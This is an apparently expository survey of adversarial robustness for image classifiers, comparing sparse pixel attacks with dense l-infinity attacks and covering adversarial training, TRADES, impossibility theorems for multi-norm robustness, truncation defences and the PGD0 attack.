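# Adversarial training against sparse perturbations, and the trade-off between robustness to different kinds of attack

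## Sparse attacks, dense attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject uses image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in a picture's brightness values and return one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "frog". A small alteration in the right places can make the network answer "frog" while a person still sees a truck. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with noticing this first. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks made a network misclassify pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no eye can detect.

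That attack changes every pixel a little. An attacker can also overwrite a few pixels completely and leave the rest alone. The literature calls a change to few pixels sparse, and one that may spread over the whole picture dense. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses a random search to choose which pixels to overwrite and with what colours. On ImageNet pictures of 50,176 pixels, overwriting 50 was enough to raise the error of two ordinary networks to 98.2% and 95.8%.

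Researchers have studied dense changes more, partly because they are mathematically convenient, but sparse changes are arguably more likely to occur outside the laboratory. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) compare sparse changes to failed pixels, a sticker on an object or dirt on a windshield, and they find it quite unrealistic that an attacker would slightly adjust every pixel and colour channel. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, also mention broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs. Croce and colleagues point out that in malware detection and in text, the domain itself limits an attacker to changing a few features of the input. A drawback for the attacker is that overwritten pixels are usually visible, because their colours clash with their surroundings.

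The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm attacks the training pictures, and the network learns from the attacked versions. This works, up to a point, against the kind of attack used in training. To find out whether it also works against other kinds, we need to define exactly which changes each kind can make.

### The size of a change

A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make to an input and what the attacker knows about the classifier. A white-box attack uses the classifier's gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input raises the classifier's error fastest. A black-box attack uses only the classifier's outputs. The attacker may usually make any perturbation up to a size limit, called the budget and written ε.

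Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, the list of $n$ differences between the attacked picture and the original. For $p \geq 1$ its size is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p = 2$ it is the Euclidean length. As $p$ goes to infinity, it approaches the largest absolute change, the l-infinity size. The l0 size counts the nonzero entries of $\delta$. Strictly, it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same.

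"Places" can mean pixels or colour channels. A colour pixel holds three values, for red, green and blue, and Carlini and Wagner count it once if any of the three changes. Croce and Hein, in their 2019 paper, write that count as

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \max_{j=1,2,3} \mathbf{1}[\delta_{ij} \neq 0],$$

where $i$ runs over the $d$ pixels, $j$ runs over the three channels, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An l0 size without further comment means pixels, but some authors count channels singly, and the difference is large. An attacker with $k$ pixels controls $3k$ values, and an attacker with $k$ channels controls only $k$. Croce and colleagues measured the gap at a budget of 24 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They attacked a network that its makers had trained to resist l1 perturbations. It still classified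 19.0% of the test pictures correctly when the search could change 24 pixels, and 61.7% when the search could change 24 channels. Anyone who misses the unit could take the second figure for a defence three times as good.

Structured sparse perturbations confine the changed pixels to groups, such as rows, columns or square patches. Zhong and Liu define the group l0 size as the smallest number of groups that together cover every changed pixel. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels square, so a budget of one row allows 32 changed pixels, and a budget of one 5 × 5 patch allows 25. If each pixel is its own group, the group l0 size equals the ordinary l0 size.

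The same change to an image can be large by one of these measures and small by another. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. The usual budgets are 20 pixels in l0, 12 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity, which is eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Overwriting 20 pixels changes 60 values by at most 1 each, so the l1 size can reach 60 and the l2 size √60, about 7.7. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an l1 size of 3,072 × 8/255, about 96.4, and an l2 size of √3,072 × 8/255, about 1.74.

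| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | Pixels changed (l0) | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual budget | 20 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 20 pixels, every channel by 1 | 20 | 60 | 7.7 | 1 |
| All values by 8/255 | 1,024 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One value by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All values by 0.0039 | 1,024 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.0039 |
| One value by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All values by 0.009 | 1,024 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.009 |

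The 20-pixel attack is about fifteen times the l2 budget and about thirty times the l-infinity budget. These figures assume that each channel moves by a full 1, which is possible only if it starts at 0 or 1. But even a mid-grey pixel can move by 0.5 per channel, and changing 20 of those still exceeds the l1, l2 and l-infinity budgets. The dense shift is eight times the l1 budget and changes fifty times the permitted number of pixels.

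The l1 and l2 sets do not fit inside the others either. Changing one value by 1 stays within the l1 budget but exceeds the l2 and l-infinity budgets. Spreading the l1 budget evenly changes every pixel, by 0.0039 per value, so an l1 perturbation need not be sparse. Zhong and Liu give this as their reason for working with l0 directly. The last two rows show the same for l2. A single change of 0.5 exceeds the l-infinity budget, and an even spread exceeds the l1 and l0 budgets.

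So none of the four sets contains another. Croce and Hein (2021) explain in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* that this is deliberate for the l1, l2 and l-infinity sets. With an l1 budget of 96.38 or more, the l1 set would contain the whole l-infinity set at 8/255, so robustness to l1 perturbations would guarantee robustness to both. An l1 budget of 12 is too small to give that guarantee. The sets do overlap. For example, a shift of 8/255 on 20 pixels has l1 size 1.9 and l2 size 0.24 and satisfies every budget in the table.

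### Training on attacked inputs

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that later work took over. Training looks for network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $x$ is a picture and $y$ its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the pictures come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The loss $L$ grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and the pixel values of $x+\delta$ must also stay between 0 and 1. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If the loss is small enough for every $\delta$ in $S$, no permitted attack can succeed. The formula places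 no condition on perturbations outside $S$, so it does not guarantee robustness to other attacks.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network of realistic size, so training approximates it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot s(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. $s$ turns it into a direction suited to the norm, $\alpha$ is the length of the step, and $\Pi_S$ moves the result to the nearest point of $S$. (The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss.) For l-infinity, $s$ keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves up or down by $\alpha$, and $\Pi_S$ clips any entry of the perturbation whose size exceeds ε. For l2, $s$ divides the gradient by its length. For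 l1, the usual attacks step only along the gradient's largest entries. The fast gradient sign method takes a single sign step of length ε. It is a weaker attack but needs much less computation, which matters because the attack runs inside every training step.

To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better solutions, though they granted that isolated ones might exist. This is good evidence, but it concerns l-infinity perturbations.

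The l0 set is harder to search because it is not convex. For example, the average of two 20-pixel changes can touch 40 pixels. Croce and Hein showed in 2019 how to bring a change back into the set by keeping the $k$ pixels where it matters most and resetting the rest. But the reset can undo most of what the gradient step achieved, so the attack stalls. Croce and colleagues found that PGD, which estimates robustness accurately for l-infinity and l2, is unreliable for l0. To address this, Zhong and Liu built Sparse-PGD (sPGD), which updates the choice of pixels and the values written into them separately.

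A second training loss recurs throughout the literature. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts: pictures that the network gets wrong even when clean, and pictures that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L(f(X), Y) + \max_{X' \in B(X,\epsilon)} L(f(X), f(X'))/\lambda \Big].$$

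$X$ is the clean picture, $Y$ its label, $f$ the network's output, and $B(X,\epsilon)$ the set of pictures within the budget of $X$. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean pictures. The second penalizes predictions that change under attack, and it doesn't use the label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the penalty used in practice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. PGD supplies $X'$ here too, but the search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the picture, because at $X' = X$ the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

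The coefficient $1/\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes predictions that change under attack. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under an l-infinity attack of 0.031 (close to 8/255) rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. They also give a toy example of the conflict, in which the correct label alternates along a line in intervals of width ε. A classifier that is perfect on clean inputs fails on every attacked input, whereas one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time on both. $\lambda$ adjusts the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness within a single threat model, but it does not directly control the trade-off between robustness to sparse and to dense attacks.

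### Accuracy under one attack and under several

Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. This is an upper bound on true robustness, because the attack may miss perturbations that would work. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs, shows how loose the bound can be. In early tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner later wrote stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of the pictures.

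Such figures are easy to check when one set of perturbations lies inside another. Two 3 × 3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so any perturbation confined to them also fits a budget of 20 pixels placed anywhere. A network's true accuracy against 20-pixel perturbations therefore cannot be higher than its true accuracy against the patches. If its measured accuracy on the same test pictures is higher against the 20-pixel attack than against the patch attack, the 20-pixel attack has missed some perturbations that fool the network.

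*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) defines two ways to combine results across several perturbation sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$. The first is the average error over the sets. The second is the error against an adversary who picks, for each input, the worst perturbation from all the sets together. The share of inputs still classified correctly against this adversary is the union accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh think the average shows a trade-off most clearly, but that the union is the more natural measure for security, since a real attacker has no reason to stick to one norm.

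Suppose a network scores 90%, 80% and 70% under three attacks. The average is 80%, but the union accuracy, which is the share of pictures classified correctly under all three attacks, depends on which pictures fail. If every picture lost to the milder attacks is also lost to the harshest, the union accuracy is 70%. If no picture fails under more than one attack, the losses of 10, 20 and 30 points add up, and the union accuracy is 40%. Any value in between is possible, so the union accuracy cannot be calculated from the three scores alone.

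The average can also hide very low accuracy against one kind of attack. Croce and Hein evaluated a CIFAR-10 network trained only against l-infinity attacks. At the usual budgets, its accuracy was 48.1% against l-infinity attacks, 59.8% against l2 and 7.7% against l1. The average is 38.5%, but the union accuracy is 7.7%.

### What the evidence has to settle

Zhong and Liu claim state-of-the-art robustness against sparse attacks for the networks they trained with sPGD. Whether that claim is fair depends on which rival defences they compared, at what budget, and on how much of the measured accuracy would survive a better attack. Even if it is fair, it is little evidence of robustness to dense attacks, because the 20-pixel set and the l-infinity set have so little in common. Training on sparse perturbations might raise robustness to dense ones somewhat, lower it or leave it unchanged, so the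 same network has to be tested under both. A further question is whether one network can do well on the union of the two sets at all, and what it gives up to do so. Combining two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, is not a sure solution, since Tramèr and Boneh note that such an ensemble may be robust to neither type.

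## What theory says about robustness to several norms

Experiments can show that one training method fails to protect a network against two kinds of attack at once, but showing that every method would fail takes a theorem. Tramèr and Boneh proved that on one artificial classification task, any classifier's error, averaged over an l1 attack and an l-infinity attack, is at least 50%, which is no better than guessing. Tsipras and colleagues had introduced the task in earlier work.

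### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each input in the task has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ features. One feature is strong and $d$ are weak:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}.$$

The strong feature equals the label with a probability $p_0$ of at least one half. The weak features are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

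With 10,000 weak features and $\alpha = 2$, the value of $\eta$ is 0.02. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 50.8% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has mean $0.02y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise pushes it more than two standard deviations toward the wrong label. The sign of the average therefore classifies about 97.7% of inputs correctly.

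An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04 against the label. Their average then centres on $-0.02y$, and its accuracy drops to about 2.3%. The same attacker can move the strong feature only from 1 to 0.96, which leaves its sign unchanged. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but using the whole budget on the weak features moves their average by only 0.0002 and lowers its accuracy from 97.7% to 97.6%.

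So a classifier that reads only the strong feature resists the dense attack and fails under the l1 attack, and a classifier that averages the weak features does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem rules out any cleverer combination. Let $S_\infty$ contain all perturbations of l-infinity size at most $2\eta$, let $S_1$ contain all perturbations of l1 size at most 2, and let $R(f;S)$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ against the worst perturbation in $S$. Then every classifier $f$ satisfies

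$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[R(f;S_\infty) + R(f;S_1)\big] \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A classifier that always answers +1 reaches this limit, since it is wrong half the time under either attack. The error against the union of the two sets is at least as large as the average error against each, so union accuracy cannot exceed 50% either.

The proof needs only two attacks, neither of which depends on the classifier. The l-infinity attacker adds $-2y\eta$ to every weak feature, and the l1 attacker replaces $x_0$ with $-x_0$. After the l-infinity attack, an input with label +1 has a strong feature that still looks like +1 and weak features that look like −1. After the l1 attack, an input with label −1 also has a strong feature that looks like +1 and weak features that look like −1. The two attacked inputs have exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

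To turn this into numbers, let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that $f$ answers +1 when the strong feature looks like +1 and the weak ones like −1, and let $p_{-+}$ be the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. The accuracy of $f$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p_{+-} - p_{-+}) \;\text{ under the l-infinity attack,} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p_{-+} - p_{+-}) \;\text{ under the l1 attack.}$$

These add up to 1 for any $f$. An attacker who adapts to the classifier can only lower them. The argument holds for any network and any amount of training data, so a bigger model or a better training loss would not help.

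The l1 attack in this proof changes a single value, so the proof also covers an l0 attacker who may change one value by up to 2, and it gives the same 50% limit for a sparse and a dense attack together. Tramèr and Boneh don't spell out that case, but they extend the theorem to other pairs of norms. They also prove a similar result for l-infinity noise against small rotations and translations, which in their model can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions. With $N = 49$, enough for shifts of up to three pixels each way, one classifier has an error below 10% against the noise and another has an error below 10% against the shifts, but any single classifier has an error of at least about 42.5% averaged over the two attacks.

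### Attackers who mix two kinds of change

Union accuracy is measured against an attacker who picks one kind of perturbation for each input. Tramèr and Boneh also consider an attacker who uses a fraction $\beta$ of one budget and $1-\beta$ of the other on the same input. Mixing the two gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, because the damage from the mixture is a weighted average of the damage each perturbation would do with its full budget, and so cannot exceed the larger of the two.

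A nonlinear classifier can be much more vulnerable to the mixture. Keep the 10,000 weak features, let the strong feature be right 97.7% of the time, and change the budgets to 0.03 in l-infinity and 3 in l1. The first theorem no longer applies, because 0.03 is too small to reverse the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh give a classifier that does fairly well:

$$g(x) = \text{sign}\Big(3\,\text{sign}(x_0) + \tfrac{2}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i\Big).$$

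Since $g$ uses only the sign of $x_0$, the strong feature contributes at most 3 in either direction, however far an attacker pushes it. An l1 attacker can reverse that contribution, but the rest of the budget barely moves the sum of the weak features. In this example, $g$ is right about 99% of the time on clean inputs and about 67% of the time against the union of the two attacks.

The mixing attacker uses two thirds of the l-infinity budget (0.02 per weak feature) and one third of the l1 budget (a total change of 1). This moves $x_0$ to zero and centres every weak feature on zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. Good union accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a nonlinear classifier is robust to combined attacks. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on CIFAR-10, networks were about as robust to mixtures of l1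 and l-infinity noise as to their union, as expected if the networks are nearly linear close to each picture.

### What a linear classifier gets for free

Linear classifiers make the conflict between norms easy to calculate. Such a classifier answers according to the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ a constant. Suppose it classifies an input correctly with margin $m$, the distance of the score from zero. An attack works if it moves the score by at least $m$ in the wrong direction. With budget ε, the largest possible move is

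$$\epsilon \max_i |w_i| \;\text{ in l1}, \qquad \epsilon\,\|w\|_2 \;\text{ in l2}, \qquad \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| \;\text{ in l-infinity}.$$

A classifier should spread its weight over many values to resist l1 attacks, but concentrate it on a few to resist l-infinity attacks. The first strategy again corresponds to averaging the weak features, and the second to using the single strong feature. One reviewer of Tramèr and Boneh's paper noted that Demontis and colleagues had already described this conflict for linear classifiers in 2016, building on 2009 work by Xu and colleagues.

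A linear classifier that does resist both attacks gets something in return. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p \geq 1$*, start from the fact that a linear classifier cuts the space of inputs into two half-spaces. If the l1 set and the l-infinity set around a picture both lie on the correct side, then so does every point on a line between them, and therefore the whole convex hull, which is the smallest convex set that contains both. The hull reaches further than the two sets do. With budgets $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_\infty$ in $d$ dimensions, where $\epsilon_\infty < \epsilon_1 < d\epsilon_\infty$, the smallest $l_p$ size of any perturbation outside the hull is

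$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{\big(\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - a + a^q\big)^{1/q}}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $a$ is the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 and 8/255, the ratio is 382.5 and $a$ is 0.5. For l2, where $q = 2$, the formula gives $12/\sqrt{382.25}$, or about 0.61. So a linear classifier that withstands both attacks automatically withstands the usual l2 budget of 0.5.

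A short calculation confirms the figure. If the classifier resists both attacks, then $\max|w_i| < m/\epsilon_1$ and $\sum|w_i| < m/\epsilon_\infty$. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so $\|w\|_2 < m/\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$. An l2 attack with a budget of $\sqrt{12 \times 8/255}$, again about 0.61, therefore fails.

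For classifiers in general, only the two sets themselves are safe, and the region between them may not be. Croce and Hein also work out the l2 radius that fits inside the union:

$$\Big(\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this is about 0.22, less than half the usual l2 budget. The classifier $g$ above shows that the loss can occur, because the mixing attacker defeats it with perturbations that lie inside the convex hull but outside the union.

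Deep networks lie between these two cases. A network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, divides the input space into polytopes and is linear, up to a constant, within each. The convex-hull theorem applies as long as the perturbations stay inside one polytope. Croce and Hein therefore replace each budget with the distance from the picture to the nearest boundary, either of its polytope or of its predicted class. If the polytope is small, the guaranteed radius is small too, even when the network is robust well beyond that radius, so they built a training penalty, MMR-Universal, that pushes both kinds of boundary away from the training pictures. Without such training, 0.61 is a reasonable guess for a deep network but isn't guaranteed.

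### From changed pixels to an l1 budget

The same reasoning gives an exchange rate between l0 and l1. Suppose an attacker may change $k$ values of the input by at most 1 each. Against a linear classifier, the best choice is to change the $k$ values with the largest weights, which moves the score by

$$|w|_{(1)} + |w|_{(2)} + \dots + |w|_{(k)},$$

where $|w|_{(1)}$ is the largest absolute weight, $|w|_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on. Now give another attacker an l1 budget of $k$, with the same limit of 1 per value. This attacker spends 1 on the largest weight, then 1 on the next, and runs out after $k$ values, having moved the score by exactly the same amount. Against a linear classifier, then, $k$ changed values do as much harm as an l1 budget of $k$. If the l1 attacker has no limit per value, putting the whole budget on the largest weight does at least as much harm.

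Twenty colour pixels contain 60 values, so they correspond to an l1 budget of 60. The correspondence is exact when the 60 largest weights fall in 20 pixels; otherwise the pixel attacker does somewhat less harm. The usual l1 budget of 12 corresponds to 12 values, or four pixels. Resistance to the usual l1 attack is therefore no evidence of resistance to an attack on 20 pixels, although both attacks are often called sparse.

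Two extreme cases show how the three budgets compare. If all 3,072 weights equal 1, an attack on 20 pixels moves the score by 60, an l1 attack of 12 moves it by 12, and an l-infinity attack of 8/255 moves it by 96.4. If only the 60 weights in one group of 20 pixels equal 1 and the rest are zero, the first two attacks still move the score by 60 and 12, but the l-infinity attack moves it by only 1.9. The 20-pixel attack therefore moves the score five times as far as the l1 attack in both cases, while the effect of the l-infinity attack depends almost entirely on how the classifier spreads its weight.

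The l1-trained network that Croce and colleagues attacked with Sparse-RS fits this pattern. It was about three times as accurate when the attack changed 24 channels, which corresponds to an l1 budget of 24, as when it changed 24 pixels, which corresponds to a budget of 72. This is a single nonlinear network, so the result illustrates the exchange rate but does not confirm it.

The limited range of pixel values weakens the correspondence. On a mid-grey picture, changing the 60 values in 20 pixels gives a perturbation with an l1 size of at most 30. An attacker with an l1 budget of 60 can use the other 30 to change more values and do more harm. A linear classifier that withstands l1 perturbations of size 60 still withstands changes to 20 pixels, but it may not need that much l1 robustness to do so.

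Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, measured how much keeping pixels within their normal range weakens a sparse attack. Against a plain fully connected network on MNIST, the attack had to change a median of 13 pixels when they had to stay within that range, but only one when pixels could go up to 100 times as far. Against an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR, it had to change three pixels with the normal range and two without it. Theorems that let a sparse attacker write any number into a pixel therefore describe a much stronger attacker than a real image allows, at least on MNIST.

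### Few changed values among many weak features

*Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) studies that stronger attacker, who may change $k$ values by any amount. In its model, inputs with label $y$ are normally distributed around $y\mu$, where $\mu$ lists the mean of each feature. The weak features in the earlier example are the case where all the means are equal.

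No linear classifier survives even one unlimited change, because a single huge value outweighs all the others. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani get around this with truncation, an idea from robust statistics. The classifier multiplies each value by its weight, sorts the products, discards the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and adds up the rest:

$$\langle w, x\rangle_k = \sum_{i=k+1}^{d-k} s_i,$$

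where $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots \geq s_d$ are the sorted products. If the attacker writes in an extreme value, the classifier throws it away. A value that survives cannot be much larger than ordinary ones, so it does limited harm. Delgosha and colleagues prove that $k$ changes can pull the truncated sum away from the full sum on the clean input by at most $8k$ times the largest clean product.

This explains why the number of changes an attacker needs to reverse the sign of the truncated sum grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. In the earlier example, the sum of the 10,000 weak features is about $200y$, with a standard deviation of 100, and both figures grow as $\sqrt{d}$. Each change can shift the truncated sum by only a small multiple of the largest clean value, which is about 4 and grows very slowly with $d$.

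Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, prove a sharp threshold on the number of changes a classifier can withstand, for weak features with mean $c/\sqrt{d}$ and a wide class of noise distributions. If the number of changes stays below $d^{1/2-\epsilon}$ for some positive $\epsilon$, truncation brings the error to the level achievable without an attacker as $d$ grows, so in this model robustness to sparse attacks does not reduce clean accuracy in the limit. If the number of changes exceeds $d^{1/2+\epsilon}$, no classifier does better than random guessing.

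The attack behind the second half of that result already works at moderate sizes when the noise is Gaussian. For label +1, positive values are slightly more common than negative ones. The attacker replaces some of the positive values with random numbers between −1 and 1, just often enough that both labels produce the same distribution. With means of 0.02, the attacker replaces each value with a probability of 1.6%. Changing about 160 of the 10,000 weak features therefore removes all their information about the label, and a budget of 200 is nearly always enough. The replacements are within the usual range of the input, so limiting inputs to that range would not stop the attack.

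The guarantee for the defence, by contrast, is empty at this size. For normally distributed features with mean $1/\sqrt{d}$, the bound that Delgosha and colleagues give on the error is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\log d}} + \bar\Phi\Big(1 - \frac{16k\sqrt{2\log d}}{\sqrt{d}}\Big),$$

where $\bar\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and a single changed value, this comes to 0.61, which is worse than guessing. Truncation may well do better than its bound, but the theorem is about the limit of very large inputs and certifies nothing for a picture with 3,072 values.

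Delgosha and colleagues add a filter that discards the strongest features first, because truncation alone is not the best defence when some features are stronger than others. In one of their examples, the first feature has mean $d^{-1/3}$ and all the others have means proportional to $d^{-1/2}$. Discarding the first feature raises the maximum number of changes a classifier can neutralize from roughly $d^{1/3}$ to roughly $d^{1/2}$. Although the first feature is the most informative, keeping it lets a sparse attacker destroy a lot of information with one change.

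Filtering conflicts with l-infinity robustness. In Tramèr and Boneh's task, the strong feature is the only one that a small dense shift cannot reverse. A classifier that discards it to resist sparse attacks has only the weak features left, and shifting each of those by 0.04 makes them indicate the wrong class. Truncation doesn't help, because the attack changes every value slightly and creates no outliers to remove.

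Beliaev and colleagues tried truncation in real networks. They changed the first layer of a fully connected network so that each sum left out its ten largest and ten smallest products, and trained the network on Sparse-RS attacks that could change ten pixels. On MNIST, against an eight-pixel attack without the usual limit on pixel values, the truncated network kept 58.8% accuracy after 5,000 queries, while the same network without truncation fell to 0%. On CIFAR, a convolutional network with a similar change kept 53.1%, compared with 26.4% for adversarial training alone. The true robustness is probably lower, because accuracy on MNIST had dropped from 85.9% after 300 queries to 73.2% after 1,000 and was still falling when the search stopped.

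### Whether real images fit the theorems

The impossibility proofs depend on classes that overlap. In the worked example, the noise in each weak feature is fifty times its mean, so almost any combination of weak values could come from either label. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether image datasets overlap in this way by computing the l-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.212, almost seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. On MNIST it was 0.737, with a budget of 0.1. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

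If classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each picture to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than $r$. Such a perturbation leaves a picture less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from any other, so the answer doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from the way people train networks and is not inherent in these data. They also cite studies that used optimal transport, a way of matching the pictures of one class to those of another, to calculate a lower bound on the error that attacks must cause on standard datasets, and found that it was zero at typical budgets.

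Their theorem covers one distance at a time, but the reasoning extends to several kinds of attack. A classifier that resists both a 20-pixel attack and an 8/255 attack exists unless some picture can be reached from originals of two different classes. Those originals would have to differ in at most 40 pixels, or by at most 16/255 everywhere, or by at most 8/255 everywhere outside some 20 pixels. Photographs of different objects are hardly ever that similar. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured rule out only the second case, since two pictures that differ in a single pixel can be far apart in l-infinity. Still, the first and third cases seem safe to dismiss for CIFAR-10, apart from duplicates with conflicting labels. If so, Tramèr and Boneh's theorem does not apply to these pictures as a statement about every possible classifier.

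It may still describe the classifiers that training produces. Building the nearest-member classifier requires every picture a class could contain, which a finite training set does not supply. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation among the pictures in a dataset does not prove separation in the distribution they were drawn from. They also found that adversarial training and TRADES leave large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap for TRADES. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise says the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data.

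Tramèr and Boneh write that their distributions are much simpler than real data and need not show that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that current models rely on superficial statistics that resemble the weak features. If so, a network could face the trade-off on images that a better classifier would separate easily. A reviewer of their paper doubted even this, because the trade-off in their experiments looked smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST and might partly reflect peculiarities of handwritten digits.

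The evidence favours Yang and colleagues on whether a robust and accurate classifier exists for standard image sets. It doesn't settle whether anyone can train one from 50,000 images, and theory offers little help with that yet. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the training process and proves low error under attack for a simplified transformer on artificial data. However, the result covers only one norm at a time and requires $p \geq 2$, which excludes sparse attacks.

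## How sparse robustness is measured

Without a proof, we can only find out how robust a trained network is by attacking it, and with sparse perturbations the result depends heavily on the attack. Zhong and Liu attacked the same CIFAR-10 network with PGD and several modifications of it, all with a budget of 20 pixels, and measured robust accuracies from 18.1% to 58.0%. We therefore need to know how the sparse attacks work and how far to trust them before we compare defences.

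### Why projected gradient descent stalls

In their work on sparse attacks, Croce and Hein adapted PGD to the l0 set and called the result PGD0. Let $x$ be the original picture, $u$ the attacked version so far, and $k$ the number of pixels the attacker may change. One step is

$$z = u + \eta\,\frac{\nabla L(u)}{\|\nabla L(u)\|_1}, \qquad u \leftarrow P_k(z).$$

The gradient step moves all the pixels at once, so the projection $P_k$ has to undo the change in all but $k$ of them. It clips every value of $z$ to the range from 0 to 1, which gives $z^*$, and calculates for each pixel $i$

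$$\phi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{3}(z_{ij}-x_{ij})^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{3}(z_{ij}-z^*_{ij})^2.$$

$\phi_i$ is how much closer the result is to $z$ if pixel $i$ keeps its new colour instead of returning to its original one. $P_k$ keeps the $k$ pixels with the largest $\phi_i$ and restores the others. This gives the allowed image nearest to $z$, so the projection itself is correct.

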